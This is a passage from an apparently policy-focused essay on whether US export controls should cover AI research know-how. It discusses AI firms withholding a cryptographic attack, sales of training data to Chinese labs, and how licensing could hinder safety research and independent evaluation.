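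The companies withheld the attack because they, and apparently the government, thought this would give people time to switch to newer encryption standards. Export law would not have forced them to withhold it. The control list covers some technology for breaking encryption, so emailing an unpublished attack to a customer abroad might need a licence. But the companies could have published the attack, and the technology would then have been outside the EAR.

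This kind of secrecy has a precedent. IBM's designers knew of a powerful code-breaking technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, by 1974, and kept it secret after consulting the National Security Agency. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. The secret lasted about 16 years, at a time when few people outside governments studied ciphers. The 2026 secret will probably not last as long, because two companies found the weaknesses independently in recent months.

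Withholding research details also has drawbacks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days away from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Outside experts cannot check a secret result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can test a complete attack by running its code, but that a subtle speed-up often needs a human expert to check whether the computer proved the right statement. The British confirmation only partly replaces outside review, because the public has to trust the agency.

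Voluntary secrecy worked here because it served both the companies and the government. But a laboratory that wants to attract researchers or make its open-weight model popular may prefer to publish. Secrecy also depends on every company that finds the weakness keeping it secret, including companies outside the United States.

### Selling training data

Some know-how is exported as an ordinary product, such as training data. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) describes how American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build specialised training data for AI laboratories. He reports that data built by American firms also goes to Chinese laboratories and helps train their models. Policymakers have restricted chip sales to those laboratories but ignored the data. Dagher argues that policymakers can stop sales of this data under existing law.

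The EAR seem to offer ways to control sales of unpublished data and practice software. These items are probably EAR99 unless they contain something listed, so most sales need no licence today. BIS could send is-informed letters to the main suppliers, or require a licence for sales to particular laboratories by adding them to the Entity List. It could also create a control list entry, but the entry would have to distinguish a valuable set of programming exercises from an ordinary textbook.

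Data sales are easier to control than research methods. The seller knows what it delivered, a contract names the buyer, and a few large companies do much of the business. A custom dataset also records the judgement of hundreds of experts about what a good answer looks like, and a laboratory can use it without talking to them.

The main weakness of a control on selling exercises is that Chinese laboratories can work around it. They can hire their own programmers, scientists and lawyers to write exercises, or generate answers with a stronger model through distillation, and they could also buy through a company in a third country. A control would probably raise their costs and delay some projects, as the National Academies found with Soviet purchases of Western goods. Exercise sales are still a better candidate for licensing than most training methods, because each sale is a separate transaction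 that officials can see.

### Safety research and outside scrutiny

A licence requirement for capability research would also cover much safety research, because the two often use the same methods. Researchers trying to make AI safer helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method then helped turn language models into successful commercial products.

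Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate capabilities research from other work so that companies or governments can limit how much computing goes into it. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They also largely ignore activities that use little computing. Both choices are reasonable for a limit on computing but would suit an export control badly. Somebody can explain the Chinchilla ratio without using any chips, and a safety researcher covered by mistake would have to wait for a licence before talking to a colleague abroad.

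Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI development is safe. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently.

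The companies could reply that they can keep their methods secret without hiding the risks. METR saw the confidential evidence, published its main conclusions and described which kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Companies can also publish measurements without revealing the methods behind them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as acknowledging that releasing the company's pretraining loss would help competitors, but saying that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic has since released its own figures.

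This reply is fairly convincing as long as evaluators get enough access and can report what a company redacted, but it does not help independent researchers who want to repeat an experiment. Some people would prefer the opposite policy, such as Plan A, which backslashN describes. It would make algorithmic progress public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. backslashN points out that the plan gets riskier as frontier models need less computing, because a cluster too small to attract attention could eventually train one.

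Export licensing could also interfere with outside scrutiny. Anthropic can now show a secret training method to a British evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, usually without asking the government. If BIS listed such methods and required licences for every country, the company would need permission first, even if the evaluator worked for Britain's AI Security Institute. BIS could avoid this with an exception for safety evaluators, like the one it made for people who report software flaws.
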